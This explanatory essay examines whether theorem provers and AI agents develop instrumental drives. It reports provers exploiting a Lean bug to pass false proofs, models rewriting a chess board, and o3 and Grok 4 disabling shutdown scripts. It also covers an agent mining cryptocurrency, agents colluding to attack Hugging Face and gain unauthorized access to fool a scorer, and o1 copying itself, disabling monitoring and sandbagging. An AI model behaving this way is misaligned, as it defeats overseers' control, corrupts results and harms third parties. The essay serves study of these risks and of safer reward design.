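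DeepMind did not release the code or the data. Kripner and Straka (2026), in *NanoProof*, built an open prover of the same type from scratch, with a search procedure that closely follows AlphaProof's. An episode starts with a theorem written in Lean. The prover receives the list of goals it still has to prove and outputs a tactic, which is a command that either proves a goal or replaces it with simpler ones. Lean runs the tactic immediately and returns the new goals or an error. A tactic in NanoProof can be at most 24 tokens long, a token being a word or part of a word. The episode ends when no goals remain. The prover then has a proof in the shape of a tree, and its reward is:

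r = −d

Here *d* is the depth of the tree, the number of tactics on its longest branch. Suppose a proof by induction starts with a tactic that splits the theorem into two cases, one of which takes two more tactics and the other five. The proof contains eight tactics, but its depth is 6, so the reward is -6. If the eight tactics formed a single chain, the reward would be -8. The reward is therefore higher for short proofs and for proofs that divide the work into separate branches.

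A penalty for each step does not discourage a prover from using compute, because it applies to the finished proof and not to the search. A prover that tries 10,000 tactics and finds a proof of depth 3 gets a higher reward than one that tries ten and finds a proof of depth 6. Kripner and Straka limited compute by capping the number of search steps, and none of the network's tactics changes that cap. They allowed 64 steps per attempt while collecting training data and 512 in the final test, with 16 attempts at each problem.

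Since every proof earns a negative reward, a prover that earned 0 for giving up would do best to give up, like the chess robot that preferred being off to losing games. NanoProof doesn't have that option, and it saves only successful proofs for training, so the reward only ranks proofs against other proofs. The network learns from these proofs which tactic to try and how deep the rest of the proof is likely to be.

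A prover might also fail on purpose to get easier problems. NanoProof's matchmaker, the component that chooses its practice theorems, gradually stops choosing those the prover proves every time. A prover that valued all its future proofs could therefore gain by sometimes failing an easy theorem. But a deliberate failure leaves no proof to learn from, so training would not directly reinforce the habit.

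### Who gave AlphaProof its compute

Kripner and Straka list the compute that DeepMind reported for AlphaProof: 80,000 TPU-days (a TPU-day is one of Google's AI chips running for a day) for the main reinforcement learning, and another 500 per problem when DeepMind trained the system further on the problem it was trying to solve. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) describes this further training as practice on variations of the target problem. For a test set of 244 problems, this training comes to 122,000 TPU-days, more than the main run. The olympiad result took "several days of computation", according to Science Media Centre Spain's *An AI system could win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad* (2025).

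DeepMind's engineers decided that AlphaProof would get extra training, and how much. The system has no way to request another 500 TPU-days when a problem is hard. The extra training might still look like two of the basic drives from the outside, since AlphaProof uses a great deal of compute on a hard problem and improves itself in the process.

AlphaProof used about 63,000 times as much compute in total as NanoProof, by Kripner and Straka's estimate, although the two systems work in much the same way. The difference comes from what each group could afford. Kripner and Straka name a shortage of compute as a limitation of their work on NanoProof, so in this case it is the researchers who want more compute.

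### DeepSeek-Prover-V2

The Chinese company DeepSeek built DeepSeek-Prover-V2 from a general language model. The prover writes a whole proof as text, usually after reasoning about the problem in ordinary language, and an episode is one such text of at most 32,768 tokens. Ren and colleagues give the prover a reward of 1 if Lean verifies the proof and 0 otherwise.

The finished proofs often departed from the plan the model had written, so early in training a second reward penalized proofs that left out lemmas from the plan. During that period, including these lemmas, which were instrumental goals, affected the reward directly as well as helping to prove the theorem.

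The main reward has no penalty per step, so longer reasoning raises the expected reward whenever it makes a valid proof more likely. The largest version of the model wrote about 6,750 tokens per problem when prompted to reason first, and about 760 otherwise. With 32 attempts at each problem, it solved 82.4% of a standard test set with the reasoning prompt and 73.8% without it. Every token takes processor time, so the model has some control over how much compute it uses. This resembles the hypothetical prover that could request more compute, except that this model can't exceed the limit its developers set.

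Lean has its own cap on work, but a line in a Lean file can turn it off. The prompts that Ren and colleagues print include such a line, which sets the cap to zero. DeepSeek's researchers wrote that line, but a prover could write it too. A time limit set outside the Lean file, such as the 15-second limit in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026), is harder to remove.

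The researchers also decide how many attempts the model gets. The largest version solved 61.9% of the test problems with one attempt per problem, 82.4% with 32 and 88.9% with 8,192. The 256-fold increase from 32 to 8,192 attempts added only 6.5 percentage points.

In each round of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek took 256 problems, generated 32 proofs of each and compared every proof with the others for the same problem. The standard form of this method scores a proof as follows:

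A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Here *r* is the proof's reward, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over all 32 rewards. If half the proofs succeed, each success scores +1 and each failure -1. If only one succeeds, it scores about +5.6. If all succeed or all fail, the comparison provides no training signal, which is why Ren and colleagues selected problems that were hard but solvable.

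Other developers have tried more detailed rewards. *Leanabell-Prover-V2* (2025) found that a reward based on the number of tactics helped slightly, while two others, for using powerful tactics and for making progress on the open goals, did slightly worse than rewarding only success or failure. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning* gives credit for individual tactics that Lean has verified. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes a search method that adds a bonus for reaching unfamiliar proof states. The bonus rewards exploration, one of the tendencies that Omohundro derived from the drive for resources, but the prover explores only partial proofs.

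### Proofs that Lean should have rejected

In the April 2025 version of their paper, Ren and colleagues reported the surprising result that the 7-billion-parameter version of their model solved 13 problems from the Putnam university competition that the 671-billion-parameter version could not. Under the heading of skill discovery, they attributed the result to a technique involving cardinal numbers, which measure the size of sets.

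Both printed example proofs use `apply?`, a tactic that searches Lean's library for a theorem that might help. The tactic leaves behind a `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. Lean normally reports any `sorry` so that nobody mistakes the result for a complete proof.

One example concerns a square grid with *n* rows, filled with 1s and -1s so that any two different rows are orthogonal. The task is to show that if some *a* rows and *b* columns meet only in 1s, then *a* × *b* is at most *n*. The model's proof restates this inequality in terms of cardinal numbers and then calls `apply?` on the result, leaving out all the mathematical work. It never uses the fact that the rows are orthogonal.

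Lean users became suspicious within days. One user noted in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025) that one of the proofs did not use most of its assumptions. In *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, Rute (2025) attributed the problem to a bug in the front end of Lean 4.9.0, the version DeepSeek used. If a proof combined `apply?` with a certain mismatch of types, Lean failed to report that part of the proof was missing. Rute counted at least three affected proofs, including two of the small model's Putnam solutions. Elliot Glazer, lead mathematician at the research organization Epoch AI, was also concerned that the Putnam proofs relied on a hidden `sorry` (InfoQ, 2025).

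When neither model reasoned before writing a proof, DeepSeek's small model solved 23 Putnam problems with 1,024 attempts at each, and its large model solved 16. In the same mode, the large model did better on every other test set in the paper. When a weaker model beats a stronger one on a single test set, it may have found a new technique, as Ren and colleagues supposed, or it may have exploited a fault in the proof checking.

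*Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) later found the same fault in a proof by induction from the small DeepSeek model, which had compiled successfully. In its main step, the proof tries two ordinary tactics and falls back on `apply?` if they fail. The auditors had Lean list the axioms behind the theorem, and the list included `sorryAx`, which stands for a missing proof. The paper attributes this to the same bug, which it says Ren and colleagues had documented.

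Kripner and Straka's prover found 12 false proofs that were accepted by the program connecting it to Lean. This program passes on one tactic at a time, and it did not always use Lean's kernel, the small core that verifies proofs. In one case, the prover had to solve an equation for *x* and show that the answer was 47/24. It substituted a formula, assumed that *x* was not 47/24, and finished two tactics later without solving the equation.

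The program's maintainers fixed this in April 2025 by having it check the whole proof after every tactic, but the new check rejected some valid proofs that split into branches. Kripner and Straka now check only what each tactic adds and verify every finished proof again in Lean itself.

### When the checker is right and the question is wrong

A prover can also benefit from a mistake in the problem. On the Lean community's chat, Rute pointed out that some formal problems had contradictory axioms, from which a prover could prove anything. Another user, Thomas Zhu, found a faulty statement in a widely used test set and thought DeepSeek's prover had clearly exploited it. These provers could use mistakes people had already made, whereas the hypothetical agent with a reason to argue for new axioms would have to persuade people to accept them.

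Some mistakes in formal statements make a problem impossible to prove. Ren and colleagues corrected a statement about the sum of the first *n* odd numbers that a misplaced bracket had made false. For *n* = 2, it reduced to 3 = 4. A reliable checker will never accept a proof of a false statement, however long the prover searches.

Lean can't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. *AIProver* (2026) describes a system for translating mathematical research into Lean, in which Lean checks that a proof is valid and complete, and a separate judge decides whether the formal theorem matches the original. SafeVerify, a stricter checker listed in the references of *Lea* (2026), catches more of the other faults. It reruns the proof through the kernel, confirms that the prover has proved the statement it received, and allows only approved axioms. The axiom rule would catch a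 hidden `sorry`, and the rerun would catch NanoProof's 12 false proofs, but neither would help if a person had typed the wrong theorem.

### Search pressure without a drive

A large search can find an extremely rare fault. Suppose a bug makes the checker wrongly accept one in 5,000 attempts at a certain problem. The chance that it wrongly accepts at least one is about 0.6% with 32 attempts and about 81% with 8,192. The prover does not have to look for the bug, because the researchers keep whatever the checker accepts.

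Training can then make the fault more common. If 31 honest attempts at a hard problem fail and one false proof passes, DeepSeek's method gives the false proof a score of about 5.6, compared with 1 for an honest proof of a problem that the model solves half the time. A false proof therefore gets the most reinforcement on the problems where honest success is rarest. NanoProof's penalty for each step could add to the effect, since a false proof can be much shorter than a real one.

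Rute wrote that DeepSeek's model had learned to exploit the bug. Training may well have made the model exploit it more often, but even if it didn't, more than a thousand attempts at each problem could have produced a few such proofs, and the printed proofs look the same either way.

None of this required a model of the world outside mathematics. Kripner and Straka observe that a prover that writes a proof without feedback from Lean has to work out how each step changes the goals, so it needs a kind of world model of Lean. An accurate model of what Lean accepts will include any bugs in Lean, but it need not include the computer that runs Lean or the people who own it.

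These cases are reward hacking, much like the tic-tac-toe player that won by crashing its opponents. They are not evidence of a drive for resources, because a false proof doesn't give the prover more memory, processor time or money. The exploit also tends to save compute, because the attempt ends when the proof passes the checker. The false proofs would stop working once somebody fixed the software, as would the distant moves in tic-tac-toe.

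Someone who expects provers to develop the drives can still learn from this. Training reinforced, or at least did not prevent, an unintended way of earning reward. The same process could have reinforced requests for more compute if the provers had been able to make them, so it is important to know what their successors can do.

### From provers to general agents

Numina-Lean-Agent, which appeared in January 2026, has a much wider action space because it is built on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which can read and edit files and run commands (*Numina-Lean-Agent*, 2026). The system's developers chose a general coding agent partly because formal mathematics involves many tasks besides proving, such as organizing a large collection of Lean files.

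In issue 442 of his newsletter *Import AI*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark lists the tools the developers added. One lets the agent analyze and change Lean projects and run code. Another searches for existing theorems. A third uses Google's Gemini models to write informal solutions, and a fourth lets the agent consult other language models when it is stuck. A team used this system to solve all the problems from the 2025 Putnam competition. Two experts also worked with it on and off for less than two weeks to formalize a research result in more than 8,000 lines of Lean. The agent introduced about 70 definitions, lemmas and theorems of its own for that formalization.

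Numina-Lean-Agent can change files, run code and call models on other companies' servers. Whether it can reach the rest of the internet depends on how its operator sets up the computer. The agent decides when to ask another model for help, which brings in extra compute. Its developers built that option for this purpose, so using it is not a sign of a drive. But the agent meets one of Omohundro's premises far better than AlphaProof does, because some of its actions can affect its own situation.

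It is also harder to tell what Numina-Lean-Agent was rewarded for. AlphaProof and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 became skilled at formal proof through training in which Lean checked the results. Numina-Lean-Agent relies on general models that companies had trained on many kinds of tasks, and nobody can write the result of that training as a single formula like r = −d. We can infer little about what the training reinforced from the agent's current task of proving a theorem.

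*AIProver*, from October 2026, combines the two approaches. Its developers train a language model further and also optimize the software around it, known as the harness. The harness determines which tools the model can use, what information it keeps between steps and when it stops. In AlphaProof, people set the stopping point. If an automatic process adjusts the harness to improve results, and versions that run longer find more proofs, that process could favour longer runs. The system would then use more compute, up to any limit its operators enforced from outside, even if the model had no preference for using more.

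The AI companies' best-known mathematical results now also come from general models. In February 2026, OpenAI tried an internal model on ten research problems, and it acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was hard to establish without experts. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that a model had disproved a 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that summer, and Axios reported in *AI is changing math* (2026) in September that Anthropic and Google had also announced mathematical advances. The results OpenAI published in October came from an unreleased model.

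An internal version of a model called Astra produced the ten results from the summer. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes OpenAI as saying that the tokens needed to find the solutions would have cost roughly $2,000. People then used the same model to prepare the manuscripts, and the model formalized the arguments. Willison (2026) took the $2,000 to be the cost per problem, but the wording Mowshowitz quotes suggests it was the total. Willison also noted the lack of information about how many other problems the model had failed to solve, which makes the cost of a typical success hard to judge.

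A token count measures how much a model wrote, not what it could do while writing. OpenAI's result is closer to DeepSeek-Prover-V2 on a larger scale if the model only returned text, and closer to Numina-Lean-Agent if it could run programs, save files and use the internet. The finished proofs would look the same in both cases, so we can't tell from them whether the model could act on its own situation.

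## Have AI agents set to play chess or do mathematics acted on such drives?

Researchers have given language-model agents narrow tasks, such as winning a chess game or solving mathematics problems, on computers where the agents could also edit files and run commands. Like Numina-Lean-Agent, these agents fit Omohundro's premises much better than AlphaZero or AlphaProof does, because their outputs could affect the computers they were working on.

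### Beating Stockfish by changing the game

In 2025 Palisade Research, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, had language models play chess against Stockfish. Some altered the stored position in their own favour instead of relying on legal moves. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's model o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of its games and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 in 8%. The paper doesn't give the number of games, so it is hard to judge how precise these rates are.

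The models were especially likely to cheat when Palisade told them they could not win by normal play. That statement rules out legal moves as a way to win, but it might also serve as a hint to try something else.

Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, accept that o3 often cheated. They object to Palisade's definition of a hack. Palisade counts unexpected moves as hacks because the model might be trying to confuse Stockfish, but such a move might simply be a bad one. This objection doesn't apply to the figures of 74% and 8%, which cover only attempts to rewrite the board.

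Broersen thought it impossible for a chess program to start looking for ways to win outside the game. o3 isn't a counterexample, because although its task was as narrow as Stockfish's, chess moves were only a small part of what it could output.

The cheating doesn't match any of the drives on Omohundro's list. Rewriting the board doesn't keep a model running or give it more compute. The closest parallel is his example of a chess robot that raises the number in its win register instead of playing. An instruction to win may not make clear whether winning this way counts.

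### Mathematics problems with a shutdown warning

Another Palisade experiment more closely resembles the example of unplugging the chess robot. A model had to work through a series of mathematics problems, requesting them one at a time. Partway through, it received a warning that requesting the next problem would shut the computer down.

Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, reports that o3 rewrote or disabled the shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs when Palisade did not instruct it to comply. When Palisade told it to "allow yourself to be shut down", it interfered in 7 of 100. Claude and Gemini models almost always allowed the shutdown.

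The difference between the two wordings is too large to be due to chance. With 100 runs each, the 95% confidence intervals for how often the model resisted shutdown are roughly 70% to 86% without the instruction and 3% to 14% with it. Even 3% would be worrying in a model explicitly told to let people switch it off.

By the causal-diagram test, o3 could have had a control incentive over the shutdown, because its commands could affect whether the computer stayed on and therefore whether o3 could finish the problems. By Omohundro's argument, a system whose goal is to finish them would resist being shut down. But a model that is merely unsure which of its instructions matters more might also resist.

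### The comparison with ape-language research

Summerfield and colleagues think that studies of this kind repeat the mistakes of researchers who tried to teach sign language to apes in the 1960s and 1970s. Those researchers relied on striking anecdotes, such as a chimpanzee called Washoe signing "water bird" when she saw a swan, but nobody had worked out how often such combinations would occur by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace later went through recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs.

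The conflict in the shutdown experiment came from the researchers' own instructions, which told models to finish a set of problems and also to accept being shut down before finishing. Summerfield and colleagues suggest testing whether models waver in the same way over something harmless. Researchers could instruct a model to recommend one dessert and also inform it that another is better. If the model sometimes recommended one and sometimes the other, nobody would call it a threat to humanity, but Summerfield and colleagues consider that result formally equivalent to the shutdown result.

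If models in this comparison put the main task first equally often in both situations, shutdown has no effect beyond that of an ordinary conflict between instructions. If they do so much more often when the alternative is shutdown, something about shutdown itself must affect the result.

Summerfield and colleagues also note that much of the research appears in blog posts and social media threads. As far as they could tell, none of the main studies they reviewed as evidence of scheming (covertly pursuing goals that conflict with people's) had passed peer review. They want better experiments because they take the risk seriously, and they don't conclude that AI systems cannot scheme. They also concede that AI systems, unlike the apes, are improving quickly.

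### What happened when the instructions were clearer

*Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes an experiment with the kind of control that Summerfield and colleagues asked for. Google DeepMind's interpretability team built its own version of Palisade's set-up for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model had to collect all the problems before it could submit any answers, so a shutdown partway through would stop it from completing the task. The team ran 1,000 episodes under each set of instructions.

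| Instructions to Gemini 2.5 Pro | Complied immediately |
|---|---|
| Solve the problems, with no advance mention of a shutdown | 7% |
| Solve the problems, but allow a shutdown if a warning appears | 84% |
| Allowing a shutdown takes priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, but the shutdown will also wipe the model and a newer one will replace it | 100% |
| Shut down after submitting the answers | 100% |

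The 7% figure covers only the episodes in which Gemini immediately asked for the next problem. The team counted anything else as a failure to comply, including attempts to submit the answers early or save them, so the other 93% did not necessarily involve sabotage. Palisade counted only successful sabotage. In the 16% of episodes where Gemini failed to comply despite the advance instruction, its actions ranged from looking at the files to trying to disable the shutdown script.

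Some of the failures may have been attempts to obey. The team noticed that Gemini sometimes stopped issuing commands because it thought this was how to accept a shutdown. The clearer instructions therefore told it to keep requesting problems, in addition to stating which instruction took priority. With these instructions, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also made no attempt to avoid shutdown in 500 episodes each. This result matters because Google has an interest in a harmless explanation of Gemini's behaviour.

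The team read Gemini's written reasoning. Every time Gemini failed to comply despite the advance instruction, it wrote that it needed to finish its task or at least save its work. It also wrote that the shutdown message might be part of the real challenge in 33% of its failures without the advance instruction and 89% of those with it.

One commenter thought the advance instruction was already clear enough, and asked whether someone taking a quiz would try to hide their pen after being told to let another person take it. A member of the team replied that an escape room was a better comparison. If a voice announced that picking up the key would end the game early, a player might reasonably think this was part of the game.

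The most informative result is for shutdown after the task, because a system that wanted to continue existing, or to solve more problems later, would have a reason to resist then too. Gemini, o3 and o4-mini complied every time, as one would expect if their goals ended with the task.

Telling Gemini that the shutdown would wipe it is a weaker test of whether it prefers to stay on than it seems. Suppose a model assigns a utility of 1 to doing what its user most wants, plus 0.1 to staying on. If the model assigns a 60% chance to the user most wanting the problems finished, resisting is worth 0.7 and complying 0.4, so it would resist even without the preference for staying on. If clear instructions reduce that chance to 1%, resisting is worth 0.11 and complying 0.99, so it complies. The preference changes the decision only when the chance is between 45% and 50%.

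The only episodes in which Gemini learned that it would be wiped were ones where its instructions already settled what it should do. A mild preference for survival could not have shown up in those episodes, and the team accepts that its results do not rule one out. It also acknowledges that resistance might return in a modified environment or over more runs. Zero failures in 1,000 runs is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%.

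### Palisade's reruns

Palisade had meanwhile tried its own clearer wordings and found that they reduced resistance but did not end it. Google DeepMind tested those wordings and found them less effective than its own. Both groups had tried to tell the models the same thing, so the difference shows how much small changes in phrasing can matter.

In October 2025 Palisade published further tests in which it told models more forcefully that allowing shutdown overrides every other instruction. Chin reports that resistance fell but persisted in most of the models. xAI's Grok 4 still interfered about 90% of the time. *Existential Indifference* (2026), a paper in favour of AI systems with no preference for their own survival, reports that Palisade's study included more than 100,000 trials with 13 models, and that the highest rate of resistance under explicit instructions not to interfere was 97%.

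The reruns included too many trials for the result to be dismissed as a few selected anecdotes. They also make ambiguous instructions a poor explanation for Grok 4's behavior, unless it treated a plain statement of priority as another part of the puzzle. The large differences between companies' models suggest that the behavior is partly due to how each company trains them.

Palisade also found more resistance when it told models that they would never run again, and called this survival behaviour. The models may instead have resisted in order to finish their task, because permanent shutdown would prevent them from completing the problems later, as they might after a restart. To separate the two effects, researchers could give models the same information after they have submitted their answers.

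In December 2025 Palisade repeated the test with a robot. According to Chin, an instruction to allow shutdown again reduced the resistance without eliminating it.

### Whether protecting the task counts as a drive

A critic commenting on the Google DeepMind post argued that the team had explained away the behaviour that instrumental convergence predicts. On this view, clear instructions work because current models give more weight to following them than to the advantages of staying on. The critic expected those advantages to matter more as companies train models on longer tasks.

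A researcher who had worked on the study replied that there are two kinds of instrumental convergence. In the narrow kind, a model avoids shutdown because shutdown would stop it from completing a task somebody has just given it. In the general kind, training has made the model tend to preserve itself whatever the task. The researcher thought that the narrow kind, together with ordinary instruction-following, was enough to explain the results.

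The critic considered this distinction unimportant. A model needs no lasting wish to survive if each new copy can work out, from whatever task it receives, that being switched off would interfere with the task. Omohundro's argument supports the critic, because a model that resists shutdown to finish its mathematics problems is doing what his chess robot does, though for a much shorter time.

But the length of time affects how dangerous the behaviour is, as it did for the robot that valued only today's game. The researcher also argued that if people can set a model's goal with a sentence, they can add another sentence that puts shutdown first. The critic doubted that this would work for long, because people would have to think of every harmful shortcut in advance. For example, an instruction about shutdown would not stop a model from reporting its user to the government.

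### An agent that mined cryptocurrency

The chess and mathematics studies did not test whether models would acquire compute. Newspapers described another agent, ROME, as acquiring compute. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes how a research team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba built ROME, a language-model agent for programming tasks.

A firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the team's training servers. Some of it looked like cryptocurrency mining, in which computers earn digital money by performing calculations, and some looked like attempts to probe the internal network. The researchers first suspected a misconfiguration or an outside attack, but the alerts recurred over several runs and coincided with episodes in which an agent was running code. They concluded that an agent had opened a connection to an outside computer and used the team's processors for mining. The agent had not been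 instructed to do either, and its task did not require it.

Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) said the agent had gone rogue and started a side hustle. Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) linked the case to warnings about convergent instrumental goals, and Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* presented the mining as a way to get a high reward.

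The team's account supports a weaker claim than this. The team calls the events "instrumental side effects" of using tools under reinforcement learning, but doesn't explain what the mining was instrumental to. It gives no evidence that mining raised the agent's reward or that the agent planned to spend the money. The mining also used up compute that the team had supplied for training. Trading processor time for money might make sense if the agent then rented more processors with it, but the team doesn't describe any such plan.

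It isn't clear which model was responsible. The account appears in a section on preparing training data, which the team produced partly by having several existing models work through tasks. But it also refers to records from reinforcement learning, which suggests the model was ROME itself.

The team attributes the behaviour to reinforcement learning, but it doesn't report how often the behaviour occurred or compare the model with itself before that stage of training. Palisade has suggested a similar cause for resistance to shutdown. Training on mathematics and coding rewards correct answers, so it may also reinforce getting around obstacles to an answer. Chin presents this as a hypothesis. Testing it would require running one model on the same tasks before and after such training and counting how often it interfered with shutdown or took resources.

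### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents at OpenAI went much further beyond a narrow task. OpenAI was testing them on ExploitGym, a set of computer security problems in which an agent has to retrieve secret data, called a flag, by using one specified weakness in a program. The work is mostly unlike mathematics, but as in theorem proving, a computer scores the result and some problems have no solution. For an estimated 30 to 40% of the programs, the specified weakness cannot be used to get the flag.

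METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) uses more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts to reconstruct what followed. METR is a research organization that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research also took part. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them communicated on a shared message board. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Around 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

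The agents were trying to get a passing score. Within hours they had a way to produce the flags without solving the problems, but they assumed that the scorer would also read their transcripts and reject flags obtained the wrong way. They therefore looked for a way to fool the scorer. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, which METR found was a more important motive than stealing answers. OpenAI was not checking the transcripts, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

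Ambiguous instructions can't explain this as easily as they explain Gemini's behaviour. OpenAI had told the agents to use only the specified weakness and warned them that they would fail if they got the flag another way. The agents acknowledged in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside the task. They still followed the narrowest reading of the goal, since everything they did was aimed at a score.

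Along the way, the agents gained administrator rights on one of OpenAI's internal systems and the use of a rented computer outside OpenAI, which gave them more convenient internet access. This is better evidence of a drive for resources than the mining was, because the agents' messages and reasoning show that they used the computer for research into cheating.

The agents often did the opposite of protecting themselves. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, and METR saw several crash or end their own runs while giving the others information. Other agents looked for recruits with little of their budget left. One recruiter told an agent that it had no score to lose because it had already seen a flag it should not have seen.

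The agent that started the message board also gave its notes to a newer agent that had the same task and a much larger budget. It acted like the hypothetical prover that values proofs no matter who finds them, but the agents may just have been cooperative. METR reports that they were generally inclined to help peers, and one researcher noted that their training had included working with other agents.

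METR's conclusions about motives are less certain than its finding that the attack took place. The investigators had too many transcripts to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, to analyse them. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. They did not investigate how the behaviour had arisen in training.

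### Goal protection, copying and self-improvement

Most of the evidence for the remaining drives comes from experiments that gave a model a strong goal and then threatened it. In tests of OpenAI's o1 by Apollo Research, another AI safety organization, the model learned from internal messages that it would be replaced. Chin reports that it tried to copy itself in about 2% of tests and to disable its monitoring in about 5%. Without strong instructions to pursue its goal, it tried to disable monitoring in less than 1%. Apollo was testing whether o1 could recognize such strategies, not how often it would use them in ordinary work.

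In one mathematics experiment that Summerfield and colleagues review, researchers told a model that its goal was to advance human progress through mathematical research, and that it would not be deployed if it answered more than half of the questions correctly. The model then scored worse, and its reasoning mentioned the need to underperform. Its reason to hold back was similar to that of the hypothetical prover that solved fewer problems today to get easier ones tomorrow, but the researchers had supplied both the goal and the reason.

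None of these agents is known to have redesigned itself. The ones that attacked Hugging Face built better shared tools, which made them more effective, but they did not change the networks that chose their actions.

### How to tell a lasting drive from literal task completion

A model that is only trying to complete its present task should stop protecting itself once the task is over and ignore resources that can't improve its current score. A model whose goal extends to later tasks would still have a reason to keep running after submitting its answers, and to collect compute it could use only on those later tasks.

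Researchers could make the difference easier to see by testing whether a model would give up part of its score to stay on. Suppose a model has 20 problems to solve and learns that its computer will shut down for good once the model submits its answers. It can prevent the shutdown, but only by using the time it needs for two of the problems. A model that values only its current score would solve all 20 and let the shutdown happen. A model that gave up two problems to stay on might have misunderstood the task, so the researchers would need to repeat the test with different wordings and with tasks other than mathematics. If it still gave up part of its score each time, it would be showing a preference that its current task could not explain.

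## Which training designs would remove the incentive from a theorem prover?

Developers choose what to reward a theorem prover for and which outputs to give it, so they can try to remove its reasons for gathering compute or avoiding shutdown. The agent that had a week to work on 100 theorems could have both reasons. It expected to prove 40 theorems with one unit of compute, and about 52 if it used the time for five of them to get nine more units. A better reward helps only if the prover comes to value what the reward measures, and training does not guarantee that it will.

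### Reward for one theorem at a time

If developers make each theorem a separate episode, and the prover's objective covers only the current episode, the prover has no incentive to seek compute that would arrive later. It also has no incentive to avoid being replaced after the episode, or to fail a problem deliberately so that it gets easier ones later.

Compute that arrives during the episode is still valuable, because it raises the chance of a proof from 0.40 to 0.55. A time limit can keep the prover from getting it soon enough. If the week is divided evenly among the theorems, each gets about 1 hour and 40 minutes, while getting the nine extra units takes more than eight hours. But the prover might need only a minute to take over the processors of another job on the same computer. Without a time limit, this design achieves very little, since the prover that expected to search for 1,000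 years also had only one theorem to prove.

Shorter episodes also make the threat of shutdown less effective. Suppose the prover could take the nine units for a single theorem without losing any time, and its owner would shut it down at once if anyone noticed. A prover that values the whole week's proofs would be risking 40 of them to gain 0.15, so it refuses if the chance of being noticed exceeds about 0.4%. A prover that values only the current theorem risks very little, so it takes the compute unless that chance exceeds 27%.

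Rewarding single theorems has little downside when the theorems are unrelated, and developers already reward AlphaProof and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 this way. The downside is larger in a long project. If a lemma would help with ten later theorems, the prover gets no credit for that help, so people have to notice that the lemma would be useful and set it as a theorem. This design also leaves in place any incentive to exploit a bug in the proof checker, or to persuade somebody to swap the current theorem for an easier one.

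### Charging for compute

Developers can reduce the remaining incentive by subtracting a charge for extra compute from the reward:

expected reward = chance of a proof − price × extra units

Nine extra units raise the chance of a proof by 0.15. With a penalty of 0.02 per unit, the total penalty is 0.18, so the prover does better without them. With a penalty of 0.01 per unit, the total is 0.09, so the prover does better with them. The break-even penalty is about 0.017 per unit.

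No single penalty per unit of extra compute suits every theorem. If nine extra units would raise the chance of proving a harder theorem from 5% to 60%, the prover would acquire them at any penalty below about 0.061 per unit. Above about 0.111, it would never acquire all nine, because compute can't raise a probability by more than 1, though it might still acquire one or two. A penalty that high would keep extra compute from the theorems that need it most. People can avoid this problem by setting the compute budget for each theorem themselves, as DeepMind's engineers did for AlphaProof.

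The charge also has to cover compute that the prover takes without permission. Suppose the meter counts only units the prover rents through its own account. At a charge of 0.02 per unit, renting nine units lowers its expected reward by 0.03, while taking them from another user unnoticed raises it by 0.15. Without the charge, the prover could rent the units and would have no need to steal them. Metering all the compute it uses would remove the advantage of stealing, but would give the prover a reason to tamper with the meter if it could reach it.

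A penalty for each step can be too small to matter. In an experiment at Google DeepMind, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025, *MONA*) built a simple grid world in which an agent earns 1 for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 per step, to encourage speed. A camera monitors the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box falling in. With ordinary training, the agent learned to block the camera with one box and then push both boxes into the hole, earning the reward twice. The penalty would have outweighed the second reward only if this strategy had taken more than 100 extra steps.

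Developers already penalize some language models for long reasoning, so that they reason only as long as they need to. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) describes a length reward that falls as a correct answer gets longer, compared with the shortest and longest correct answers to the same question. The length reward for a correct answer never falls below a minimum.

A reward of this kind may do little to discourage a prover from seeking compute that it does need. Suppose a proof earns 1 if the prover finds it with one unit of compute and 0.8 if it needs ten. If the expected reward is 0.40 with one unit and 0.44 with ten, the extra compute still increases the expected reward. It would no longer do so if a proof that needed ten units earned less than about 0.73.

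### Approval for each step

A language-model agent might work on a theorem in two steps, by getting access to a larger computer and then writing the proof. If the proof succeeds, ordinary reinforcement learning also strengthens the habit of getting the computer. Farquhar and colleagues designed MONA, which stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, to break this connection. It trains each action on the following reward alone:

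r(MONA) = immediate reward + approval

An overseer sets the approval by estimating, without seeing the outcome, how much the action will help later. If the overseer scores the request for a larger computer at zero, the prover gets no reward for making it, even though the request would raise the chance of a proof by 0.15. Farquhar and colleagues use causal diagrams to prove that an agent rewarded in this way has no control incentive over later states or later rewards. The agent may still have a reason to mislead the overseer about the present action.

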